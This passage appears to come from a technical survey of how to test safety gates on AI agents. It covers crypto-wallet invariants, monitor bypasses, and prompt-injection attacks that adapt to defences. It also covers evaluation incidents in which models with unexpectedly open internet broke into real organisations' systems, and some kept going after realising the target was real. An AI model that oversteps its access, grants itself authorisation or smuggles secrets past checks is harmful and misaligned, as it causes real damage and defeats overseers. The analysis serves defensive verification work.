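Even when a gate stops every attack in a campaign, as the safety kernel did, that doesn't prove the rule made the difference. An AI model might have declined the harmful action anyway, or an untested tool might produce the same effect unchecked. Two studies from 2026 examine these possibilities. One switches off a cryptocurrency wallet's rules one at a time, and the other looks for tools that produce a forbidden effect without triggering the rule against it.

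### Seven rules for payments that nobody can reverse

In *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, Yin (2026) describes an agent that moves money on public ledgers such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, where nobody can reverse a completed transaction. The agent turns a user's request into one exact transaction, specifying the wallet, ledger, address, asset type and amount, and shows the user a preview.

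The goal is a property called execution fidelity. If τ is the previewed transaction and real(σ) lists every transaction that session σ causes, counting repeats, then:

real(σ) ∈ {∅, {τ}}

Either nothing happens, or exactly what the user saw happens once. A session can break this condition by carrying out something the user never saw, an altered version of what the user saw, or the right transaction twice. Yin derived seven invariants by working out what would exclude each of these:

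- **Confirm gate:** the program creates no signing key until someone has confirmed the exact transaction in the preview.
- **Sufficient balance:** just before signing, the program reads the current balance from the ledger. If it is too low, the program refuses and does not send a smaller amount instead.
- **Observed outcome:** after sending, the program looks for the transaction for up to 12 seconds. If it finds nothing, it reports "uncertain", not "failed".
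- **No phantom success:** the program never reports success for a transaction it cannot find.
- **Scoped delegation:** an agent acting for an absent user can make only the kinds of transaction that its token permits.
- **Safe retry:** the agent may not repeat a transaction until it has confirmed on the ledger that the first attempt had no effect.
- **No duplicate requests:** if an identical message from the same sender arrives again within 30 seconds, the program returns its first answer and does nothing else.

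Four of the seven guard against paying twice, which happened on 30 April 2026. The agent bought bitcoin for 200 USDT, a digital token tied to the dollar, but the program reported that the purchase had failed. The agent tried again three minutes later and spent 400 USDT in total. The developers added the safe-retry rule that week.

Yin proves that the seven invariants together guarantee execution fidelity, even if the agent misunderstands requests, repeats calls or receives messages twice. The guarantee does not ensure that the action matches what the user meant. If an unattended agent is allowed to make transfers and reads "send one unit" as ten, it can send ten without violating any invariant. The theorem also covers only one session at a time, so a duplicate message that arrives after the 30 seconds starts a new session and can cause a second payment.

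The proof assumes that the code carries out the checks correctly, and for a time the code for the confirm gate did not. A tool call includes a field that is true if the user has confirmed the transaction and false if the agent is only requesting a preview. Some software sent the word "false" as text, and Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the program accepted preview requests as confirmed transactions.

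### Switching the rules off

Yin wrote 60 prompts designed to provoke the failures the developers had seen in use, and gave them to four AI models. A response passed if it had the expected outcome. When the transaction should not go ahead, a refusal, a preview or a clarifying question passed. For comparison, each model also received the prompts with the same tools but without previews, balance checks or checks on outcomes. This comparison lasted one turn and recorded only whether the model asked for a transaction, without sending any.

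| AI model | Passed with the rules | Passed without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 81.7% | 10.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 86.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 36.8% (19 prompts) | 31.7% |

GPT-5 nano often ran out of time with the rules on, so its first figure is not very informative. It finished nine sessions, and seven of them passed.

Gemini asked for no transaction on 46 of the 60 prompts even without the rules. It produced 36 safe results with all the rules on and 34 with none, so a developer who tested it only with the rules on, and tested no other model, might have credited the rules with all 36. With Claude, the same rules appear to prevent most of the harm. Yin concludes that a test on a single AI model can show almost any benefit, and that developers should vary the model deliberately.

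A fully protected system can produce a safe result for several reasons, and running the same prompts with one rule switched off helps to separate them. If the harm now occurs, the rule was preventing it; otherwise, something else was enough to prevent it, such as the AI model's caution, another rule or the ledger itself. Removing a rule creates a broken variant like those Soni built for a model checker, except that here the fault is in running software.

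Yin switched off each invariant in turn and tested them in two ways. For the balance rule and the rule against phantom success, the full agent answered the prompts again. For the other five, small test programs imitated the production code and supplied chosen inputs, because the real program would have signed transactions once the confirm gate was off.

| Invariant switched off | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
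| Confirm gate | Test program | 5 to 8 of 20 passed |
| Sufficient balance | Full agent | Claude 83.3%, MiniMax 86.7%, Gemini 61.7% |
| Observed outcome | Test program | 5 to 8 of 20 passed |
| No phantom success | Full agent | Claude 83.3%, MiniMax 85.0%, Gemini 56.7% |
| Scoped delegation | Test program | 5 to 8 of 20 passed |
| Safe retry | Test program | 0 of 20 passed |
| No duplicate requests | Test program | 0 of 20 passed |

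With the rules on, the test programs for the confirm gate, observed outcomes and delegation passed all 20 cases. Removing either of the rules tested on the full agent changed the results by less than four percentage points. This is partly because the agent could still look up balances with another tool and notice a shortage itself, and partly because the scoring accepts any cautious response, which hides small differences. Both rules may still be useful, because when two safeguards each prevent the same harm, only removing both reveals their effect.

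The large drops have a different weakness, because the tests involved no AI model and the person who wrote the rules also chose the inputs. The tests show that each rule's code stops the failure it was written for, but not how often a real agent would run into it. Yin acknowledges this and proposes replaying recorded traffic with each rule turned off.

The confirm gate's effect on a real agent would be the most interesting to measure. A model that asks for a transaction fails the comparison test, but with the gate on, the same request produces a preview, which counts as a pass. Much of the gain of more than 70 points for Claude and MiniMax could therefore come from this one gate. A run on a simulated ledger, with an AI model choosing the actions and only the confirm gate turned off, would show how much. Yin also did not measure how often the rules obstruct harmless requests.

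### Why 108 live transactions are not a test

By the time of the paper, the wallet had carried out 108 real operations on eight ledgers and trading platforms, including 35 trades and 27 transfers between ledgers. Yin declines to count these operations as validation. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many operations would have gone wrong without the rules. The users' requests were ordinary, and a cautious or lucky agent might have produced the same record with no rules. The record does show that the system works outside a simulator and that the failures it guards against really occur. Outsiders cannot check the record, because publishing the transactions would expose the operator's finances.

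Yin is less careful with a second set of live data, from 89 runs in which agents acted on a schedule or in response to news. Thirty runs succeeded, 28 ended with the agent referring the matter to a person, 21 ended in errors, and the system blocked 10. Yin treats the share of blocked runs as a minimum for the false-alarm rate because no attacker was involved. But the system can be right to block a run even without an attacker, for example when the account is nearly empty. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require examining each blocked run.

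### Three tools that skipped the check

Yin's theorem assumes that nothing can bypass the checks. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues examined this assumption in their own system and found it false (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, 2026).

In their main simulation, an agent helps military staff evacuate casualties by requesting clearances, planning flights and handling medical records. A monitor applies three kinds of rule, which concern where aircraft and records may go, what must happen before an action, and what a text says. For example, an aircraft under the protective medical emblem may not cross the front line if a note in its cargo list mentions ammunition. The monitor tries out each proposed tool call on a copy of the simulated world and lets the real call proceed only if the result obeys the rules.

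Kekatos and colleagues also removed rules, but by kind rather than one at a time. Without the monitor, all nine of their scripted attacks succeeded. With only one kind of rule, seven succeeded, and with the best pair of kinds, three did. All three kinds together, with uncertain cases refused, stopped every attack and allowed all nine harmless runs. MonPoly, an established monitoring program, found violations of the rules about prior events at the same six points as their own code.

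Randomly varied scenarios then revealed an error that the scripted ones had missed. The monitor looked up permission under one name when the agent sent a record and under another when the agent opened a channel to a partner's computer, so it refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a channel. In the scripted attack, nobody had given permission, so both lookups failed and the mismatch did not show.

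All these tests check whether the rules produce the right decision when the monitor applies them. Kekatos and colleagues then made three attempts to defeat the enforcement mechanism itself.

They first looked for other ways to reach the same effect. Medical records had to stay out of certain computer systems, and the monitor blocked the agent from opening a channel between a record's location and a forbidden system. But three tools, which created, copied and summarized records, could put a record somewhere without any check on the location. The agent could therefore copy a record to a forbidden system, or open the channel while no protected record existed and create the record afterwards. Both methods put the record where it was prohibited without triggering any rule.

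An audit of equivalent paths revealed one of these tools, a test that changed the order of steps revealed another, and an AI agent came across the third during an ordinary run. Because all three were found by chance, a new test covers every tool that can place a record. It uses each tool to try to place a record somewhere forbidden, and the tool passes only if it refuses. All five such tools now pass.

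In the next attempt, the agent granted itself permission to release a record and then released it. The rule required someone to authorise the release, but the agent had access to the tool for granting that authority. It could defeat the rule on deleting records in the same way. The repaired monitor tracks who performed each action and ignores any authorisation that the agent issued itself. Kekatos and colleagues also report that the rule about locations still blocked the prohibited effect after the agent granted itself permission, presumably because the destination itself was off limits. The designers had not planned for the two kinds of rule to back each other up in this way.

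The last attempt tested whether the reasons given with each refusal help an attacker plan a better attack. It found no effect, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

Both defects were found after the rest of the evaluation was complete, so Kekatos and colleagues reran every experiment on the repaired system. They do not claim to have found every gap.

### How to audit a list of tools

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that completeness is "a property of the tool surface, not of the clause set". A rule such as "no medical record in a partner's system" describes an effect, but software enforces it only where a tool's code calls the check. If a developer adds a copying tool and forgets that call, the tool can copy medical records to a partner's system unchecked, even though the rules are the same and every proof about them still succeeds. In the terms used for PocketFlow, complete mediation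 is a premise of the proof, so it needs separate evidence.

An audit can start from the effects that the rules restrict and check whether each tool can produce any of them. It should also check whether the tool can change something a rule relies on, such as an approval or a spending limit. For an assistant that pays a company's bills, part of the audit might look like this.

| Tool | Can it move money? | Can it change what a rule relies on? | Test |
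|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a bill | Yes | No | Pay more than the cap |
| Refund a customer | Yes | No | Refund more than the cap |
| Schedule a payment | Yes, later | No | Schedule several that exceed the cap on the same day |
| Approve a supplier | No | Yes | Approve a new supplier, then pay it |
| Edit a supplier's bank details | No | Yes | Redirect a payment that a manager has approved |
| Run any command | Possibly | Possibly | No finite list of tests is enough |

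The gate must refuse the forbidden step in each of the first five tests. As in the safety kernel's campaign, each test also needs a matching permitted step that succeeds. The auditor should then try the steps in different orders. A gate that checks a supplier's bank details only when the manager approves the payment will miss a change made afterwards. The last tool is a shell, which the owner has to remove or confine with other software.

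The table goes out of date whenever someone adds a tool. The build process can reject any tool whose author has not declared its effects, and it can run the matching tests automatically. A false declaration would still get through, so somebody has to compare each declaration with the code.

It also helps to check a rule in as few places as possible. Yin's wallet checks its delegation rule in a single component that every request passes through before it reaches any tool. Yin notes that separate checks in each tool would give developers more opportunities to forget one. The component still relies on a list of the permissions each tool requires, and that list can be wrong.

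This audit covers only effects the agent produces through its listed tools. An agent with direct internet access has a route the table does not list.

### Test environments that were open to the internet

In 2026 several companies discovered that AI models being tested had a way around the restrictions on them. To measure how well a model can break into computers before it is released, developers give it a fictional target on a simulated network and ask it to find hidden information. They turn off some of the safeguards that released models have, so the test environment has to contain the model.

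Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers. When the models failed to reach their fictional targets or looked for other approaches, some of them gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

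Neither company knew that the connection was open. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a different kind of incident, in which its models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents within two days. The two affected organisations it initially reached had not noticed anything.

| Developer | Known incidents in Irregular's environments | How the developer found out |
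|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four, the earliest in January 2026 | It searched its own records in July and August |
| OpenAI | One disclosed | Irregular told it on 29 July |
| Meta | One disclosed | Irregular told it before 5 August |
| Google | Three, in May 2026 | Irregular told it in late July |

OpenAI (2026) and Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) both describe a misconfiguration, not a model that broke out. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google confirmed its incidents only in September. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario, in which the fictional company's name matched a real web address. The incidents are therefore not four independent failures of containment. However, Anthropic describes three different scenarios,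 so the problem may have been wider than Irregular's summary suggests.

The companies may also have had different expectations. Anthropic mentions a misunderstanding with Irregular, and a source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI developers had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Irregular points out that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. If each side expects the other to check an assumption like "this environment is closed", it can go unchecked for months.

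Anthropic's first search of the records left out a set of runs that also had internet access, according to a longer assessment it published in September. Its staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found the fourth incident. They then scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity.

With the network open, only the models' own caution could keep them from acting on real systems, much as in Yin's comparison without rules, and that caution varied. One Claude model recognised that its target was a real company but carried on, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped when it realised its target was real, but usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful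 action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Google says its model stopped in all three of its incidents.

In July Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it, and that the models had acted recklessly. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read what a model writes while it works. They would have missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. As with the self-granted permission in the evacuation simulation, the check relied on the agent's own claim about a fact that determined whether the action was allowed.

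Better reading of the logs would have helped, but Irregular explains that this was difficult because the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design. The UK's AI Security Institute caught a related problem in a test that began on 25 July, when some models it had deliberately given internet access acted outside the permitted range. According to OpenAI, monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour.

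Testing the connection directly would have been easier than either. In such a test, a program inside the environment tries to reach an outside address by every available path before a run starts, and the run goes ahead only if all attempts fail. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet paths among the measures that could have revealed the problem sooner. The company Irregular plans to recheck its environments before each run, partly because someone can register a fictional company's name as a real web address at any time.

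The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since recommended similar checks. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), they ask organisations to verify containment before restarting agents after an incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (2026) reports that this includes confirming that the list of permitted network destinations, the monitors and the shutdown mechanisms all work. The agencies also suggest placing decoys that raise an alarm if an agent gets outside its boundaries. A connection test can wrongly report that containment works, for example if the outside address it tries is offline. Running the test once in a deliberately open environment, where it must report a problem, would expose that fault.

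## What a record of no successful attacks shows

The safety kernel refused all 704 attempts to change its protected components, and Antahkarana blocked all 432 prompt injections in its test. The usual way to turn such a record into a failure rate treats attacks like throws of a die. Every attack has the same probability *p* of succeeding, and no outcome affects another. The probability that *n* attacks all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

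*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of *n* attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. The limit is about 0.42% for 704 attempts and 0.69% for 432. If the true rate were above the limit, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no successful attacks.

These limits are not very reassuring even if they are correct. An attacker with a 0.42% chance of success per attempt has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, which a program can make quickly. The limits also depend on assumptions that attacks on a gate rarely meet.

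### When 704 attempts count as five

According to *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026), the attacker had five targets, including the safety policy. A deterministic gate always gives the same answer to the same request in the same state. If the kernel's rule depends only on the target and the signature, then 140 unsigned attempts on the safety policy are one test run 140 times. The 704 attempts are then closer to five independent trials, and the upper limit is about 45%. If the same signature check protects all five targets, the attempts are closer to one trial, and the limit is 95%.

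The attempts may have differed in other ways that affect the code, which would put the effective number somewhere between 5 and 704. Survey statisticians make a rough correction for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per group and ρ measures how alike the trials in a group are, from 0 to 1. With five groups, even a slight similarity of ρ = 0.1 reduces the 704 attempts to an effective number of about 47 and puts the limit at about 6%.

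Attempts are also not independent when a language model makes the decision. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. An automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. Evidently, almost every attempt fails in some scenarios, while a few attempts are enough in others, so testers usually learn less from another attempt at the same scenario than from a new scenario.

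In their main experiments with a coding agent, Singh and Srinivasa (2026, *Where Agent Defenses Fail*) did 410 runs, but these covered 41 tasks, each run twice under each of five sets of controls with the model's randomness turned off. They describe the counts as "runs, not independent samples".

### Attackers do not choose at random

Estimating a failure rate from tests also assumes that the tests resemble later use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, require test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive. The owner of a payment gate could approximate this for ordinary customers by sampling last month's requests, but no such sample exists for attackers, who search for inputs that get through.

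Suppose a bug in the payment gate lets through one amount out of a billion possible ones. A tester who sends 704 random amounts will almost certainly find nothing, but an attacker who reads the code will find that amount and succeed every time. No single success rate describes the gate, because the rate depends on how the amounts are chosen. For security, whether a bypass exists matters more than how often random attempts succeed.

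### How likely was the suite to find a hole?

How much a clean record shows depends on how likely the tests were to find a hole if there was one. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 gates have a hole. A test suite that finds holes 90% of the time catches 270 of those gates and passes the other 30, along with the 700 sound gates, so about 4% of the 730 gates that pass have a hole. A suite that finds holes only 30% of the time catches 90 and passes 210, so about 23% of the 910 gates that pass have a hole.

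If *h* is the chance of a hole before testing and *d* is the chance that the suite finds a hole when there is one, then by Bayes' rule the chance that there is one after a clean pass is *h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*).

| Chance of a hole before testing | After a clean pass, if the suite finds 90% of holes | After a clean pass, if it finds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 7% |
| 30% | 4% | 23% |
| 60% | 13% | 51% |

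The formula does not include the number of attacks, so more attacks help only if they raise *d*. Repeating a failed request to a deterministic gate does not raise it. Two suites that each find 30% of holes would together find 51% if they miss holes independently, but only 30% if they miss the same holes.

The value of *d* depends on the type of hole. The safety kernel's campaign would very probably have revealed a kernel that approved unsigned changes to its policy, but it had no chance of revealing that an agent could read the operator's signing key, because the developers assumed that no agent could. The single-process part of the campaign used eight classes of attack, including forged instructions, replayed approvals and approvals redirected to another target. These classes are a better guide to what the campaign could find than the number of requests, which was in the thousands.

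To find a hole, a test suite must also detect that an attack has succeeded. Singh and Srinivasa planted a fake secret, then examined the changed files and the data that reached two local servers, rather than relying on the controls' own logs. In a side study of 72 runs, their automatic detector still missed three leaks because the secret had arrived in a form it did not recognise.

Finally, *d* is zero if the attack would have failed without the gate. In one group of office tasks that Narisetty and colleagues tested, no attack succeeded even on the unprotected agent, so the lack of successful attacks with the gate on gives no information about the gate. The attack has to be run with the protection off as well, as in Yin's tests of the cryptocurrency wallet. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a way to train models to resist prompt injection, reports that a program searching for attacks received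 no signal about which ones were better, so it could not improve them. The researchers declined to count the program's failure as evidence of robustness.

A gate can also achieve a perfect record by refusing everything. *BeTaL-GBI* (Spivey and Huang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a gate rejected all 768 outputs from a small language model. The gate could not parse 369 of them, and the other 399 did not fit the required format. No output reached the checks on content, so the record does not show whether those checks worked.

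### Planting faults to measure a suite

Developers can't directly calculate *d*, the share of a gate's real holes that a test suite finds, because nobody knows how many holes the gate has. They can estimate it by planting one fault at a time in a copy of the gate, running the whole suite, and recording whether it detects a bypass. If the suite finds 18 of 20 planted faults, the estimate of *d* is 90%.

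Finding all *k* planted faults is weak evidence of a suite's detection rate when *k* is small. The 95% lower limit on the rate is 0.05^(1/*k*), which is 37% for three faults and 86% for twenty. This again assumes that the faults are independent and representative of those that occur in practice. Soni's broken variants test the model checker, so they don't show how well the 432 injections would find a hole in the running gate.

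The same method can measure a gate by planting errors in its inputs. Spivey and Huang put 116 severe contradictions into invented records, and a later version of their gate detected all of them. It refused none of the 99 records they classed as clean, but 5 of 117 under a broader definition of clean. Reporting both figures is good practice because it shows how much the result depends on the definition. Spivey and Huang make no claim about attackers who adapt to the gate.

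Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones. The person who plants them tends to think of the same mistakes as the person who wrote the tests, especially if one person does both. Planted faults are also usually simple, such as a deleted check, whereas a real fault may appear only when two unusual conditions occur together.

Earlier testing makes the difference larger. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults which cause frequent failures tend to show up and be removed first, leaving those that rarely cause a failure. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A suite that finds 90% of planted faults may therefore find a much smaller share of the holes that earlier testing missed.

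Developers can make the estimate more realistic by asking an outsider to plant the faults without telling the testers what they are. They can also put back real past bugs, such as the file gate rule that accepted any path beginning with the right text, or the payment gate code that treated the word "false" as a confirmation.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many developers test defences against prompt injection with a fixed set of attacks that predates the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how much such tests miss, using 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences' methods included rewording the model's instructions, training the model to resist known attacks, using a separate detector, and relying on information hidden from the attacker.

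The researchers then attacked each defence adaptively, revising the attack after seeing the result of each attempt. They used several kinds of automated search with large amounts of computing power, and held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One model trained to resist injections had let through 2% of the fixed attacks but let through 96% of the adaptive ones. PIGuard, the most resistant of four detectors, still failed 71% of the time.

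Automated search and human participants both attacked a subset of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, even when it fails to break it. They warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the tests differed between defences. The 12 defences are not a random sample, but all of them had weaknesses that their original tests had largely missed. A fixed suite seems to have a low *d* against defences of this kind.

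Researchers have since found the same pattern with much weaker attackers. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that could see only whether an attack had worked and that revised each attack six times. These are some of their results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | What makes the decision | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
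|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A trained classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | A trained classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A language model that cleans incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Rules and a language model | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard failed 28% of the time here and 71% of the time against Nasr and colleagues' stronger attackers. The two rates are not directly comparable because the models and tasks also differed, but both depend partly on how hard the attacker tried.

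PIGuard let through 17% of adaptive attacks when the user had specified the whole task, but 54% when the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained. A test suite of only precise requests would therefore overstate how well the defence works in everyday use.

Other work supports the general finding. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50% for adaptive attacks against defences that had done best against fixed attacks. Leading models have saturated the older fixed benchmarks since autumn 2025, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). A near-zero attack success rate on those benchmarks may now be due more to the model than to the defence. Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended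 agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

### How far this applies to a deterministic gate

The figures above 90% do not apply to a gate like the payment cap. An attacker beats a detector, such as one of Ray's judges, by rewording the attack until the detector misclassifies it, but the payment cap does not read the attack's wording.

The warning about fixed tests does apply here, because the attacker can try other routes, such as targeting a language model that supplies something the gate relies on. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes agents whose actions must comply with a policy. When correct policies were fixed in advance, no adaptive attack succeeded in any of four groups of tasks. When a language model chose the policy, attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and none in the other three groups.

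Narisetty and colleagues tried this route against Progent, which uses a language model to write and update its exact rules. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed to make the language model loosen the rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey it. They used one handwritten attack on a small model and say that the result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Ma and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence. They found five defences against which fixed attacks rarely succeeded, and their adaptive attacks did better against all of these except Progent.

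The attacker can also cause harm through actions that the rules permit. In Singh and Srinivasa's experiment, a coding agent had to upload a status report to an approved service. The gate checked the upload's destination but not its contents, so an injected instruction could get a secret past the gate by adding it to the report. A stricter gate refused any upload that contained a complete line from the secret file. It stopped the attacks in the first set of tasks, but two attacks in a larger set got past it by sending only part of a line.

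A gate that accepted only the exact text of the expected report blocked both test attacks, but it also blocked both harmless reports with slightly different formatting. A version that ignored formatting differences accepted the harmless reports and still blocked the attacks, but it was tested in only four runs.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a set of exact rules for delegating powers between agents against an attacker who knew the rules completely. The rules blocked 23 of 24 forbidden outcomes. The other attack succeeded by splitting the work across two sessions, because the rules kept no record between sessions. The developers had already documented this limit, which resembles the payment gate's weakness at midnight.

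*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new tests of CaMeL, a system that tracks where an agent's data came from and restricts its use. Some injections succeeded with CaMeL's policy checks off. None succeeded with the checks on, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Some harmful actions are hard for any rule to exclude. In one of the two attacks that still succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker could alter. Several other systems have trouble with similar cases, because the user has let the document's contents determine the agent's action.

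Finally, the attacker can look for bugs in the gate's code and connections, as the testers of seL4 and Cedar did. Here, adapting means reading the source code, sending malformed requests and interrupting the network. A collection of persuasive emails would not test the gate against these attacks.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Long before AI agents existed, safety engineers found that failure-free records had limits even for systems with no attacker. In 1993, two papers examined requirements such as those for civil aircraft, which allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average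 before failing, so testers with one copy would wait over a million years for one failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average.

Fixing the bugs found in testing doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130, it was 1,054. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold.

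A repair can also introduce a new fault, so evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one. If the safety kernel's developers changed the code that checks signatures, they would need to run the 704 attempts again.

Testing time is often less of an obstacle for a gate. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, the same aircraft-style goal takes 1.3 years of testing. A payment gate could aim lower, for at most one wrong decision per million ordinary requests. About 3 million independent requests without an error would support this at the 95% level, which would take 50 minutes at 1,000 requests a second. The testers would also need a reliable way to determine the right answer to each request, such as the kind of proved model that Cedar's developers use.

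The result would apply only to ordinary requests, not to an attacker's. Fast testing removes the obstacle that Butler and Finelli described, but the test inputs must still be representative. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". The international safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing, but it acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

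### Combining proofs and tests in one argument

Neither proofs nor tests are enough alone, so safety engineers combine them in an assurance case, a structured argument that divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each and the reasons it might still be false. For the claim that a hijacked agent cannot pay out more than 100 a day, the argument might look like this.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How it could still be false | Remaining doubt |
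|---|---|---|---|
| The reservation rule keeps the total at or below 100 | Proof by induction | The model leaves out a kind of step | 1% |
| The running code follows the rule | Comparison with the model, tests with simultaneous requests | A rare input makes them differ | 5% |
| Every payment passes through the gate | Audit of tools, attacks by someone who controls the agent's process | There is a route nobody tried | 15% |
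| The recorded amounts match what the bank pays | Comparison with bank statements | The bank adds a fee later | 10% |

The percentages are invented, and in practice they would be judgements. Bayes' rule can connect some of them to test results. For example, a 30% probability that other payment routes exist falls to about 15% if attackers who would find 60% of such routes find none.

The main claim fails if any of the four smaller claims fails, so the total doubt is at most the sum of their doubts, or 31%, even if those doubts are related. A perfect proof of the reservation rule would reduce the total only to 30%, while halving the doubt about other routes would reduce it to 23.5%. The owner should therefore spend the next week looking for other routes to the bank.

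A proof can still help indirectly by freeing testers to work on the code and the connections, which raises their chance of finding a hole there. Designers can plan for this from the start. In *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) chose techniques they could describe completely in mathematics over more powerful ones they could analyse only by simulation and testing.

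Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as one failure in a billion hours. An assurance case can also look more rigorous than it is, because the people who write it choose how to divide the claim. If they leave out the row about other payment routes, the total doubt appears to be only 16%.

### Grading the evidence

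Some developers summarise such evidence in a grade that software can act on. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) grades skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill comes with a list of the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network, and is graded "unverified", "declared", "tested" or "formal". A person must approve every irreversible action while a skill is unverified, and higher grades require fewer approvals.

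To earn the "formal" grade, a skill needs a proof that it uses only the capabilities on its list. Metere combines three methods:

- **Analysis of the scripts:** a program works out every kind of effect that the scripts could have, without running them.
- **Checks on tool calls:** the runtime rejects any call that needs a capability not on the list.
- **Bounded search:** a solver looks for a sequence of calls that breaks the rules. With ten capabilities and eight calls, there are about 214 million sequences.

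The skill includes the evidence, and the runtime rechecks it at startup, so users do not have to trust whoever produced it. As in the PocketFlow proof, the language model may request anything, and the runtime has to intercept every call.

The "formal" grade measures how strong the evidence for a claim is, not how much protection the claim offers. A skill may list more capabilities than it needs and still satisfy the definition. For example, a skill with permission to read files and use the network could earn the top grade and then send a private file to a stranger. A skill whose only evidence is that testers failed to make it leak anything might be safer. Reducing human approval based on the grade would be risky without also checking the capabilities the skill lists.

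Ranking proofs and tests on a single scale also suggests that a proof shows everything a test would, which was the problem with Moon and Varshney's ranking. Spivey and Huang instead keep a register of 99 claims about their system and label each one. The labels distinguish, for example, numbers they recalculated, properties they measured on invented data, partial substitutes for the real test, and claims outside the scope of their tests.

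Spivey and Huang could test 96 of the register's 99 claims, and 95 met the stated criteria. The other claim, from their own earlier paper, was wrong. It gave 0.066 as the smallest safe value of a setting, but that was correct only for particular values of the other settings. Across the whole permitted range, the smallest safe value was about 0.326. They kept the original claim in the register and marked it as an error. All 148 of the register's automatic checks pass, including the one that confirms this error, so Spivey and Huang warn readers not to take 148 passes as proof that all 99 claims are true.
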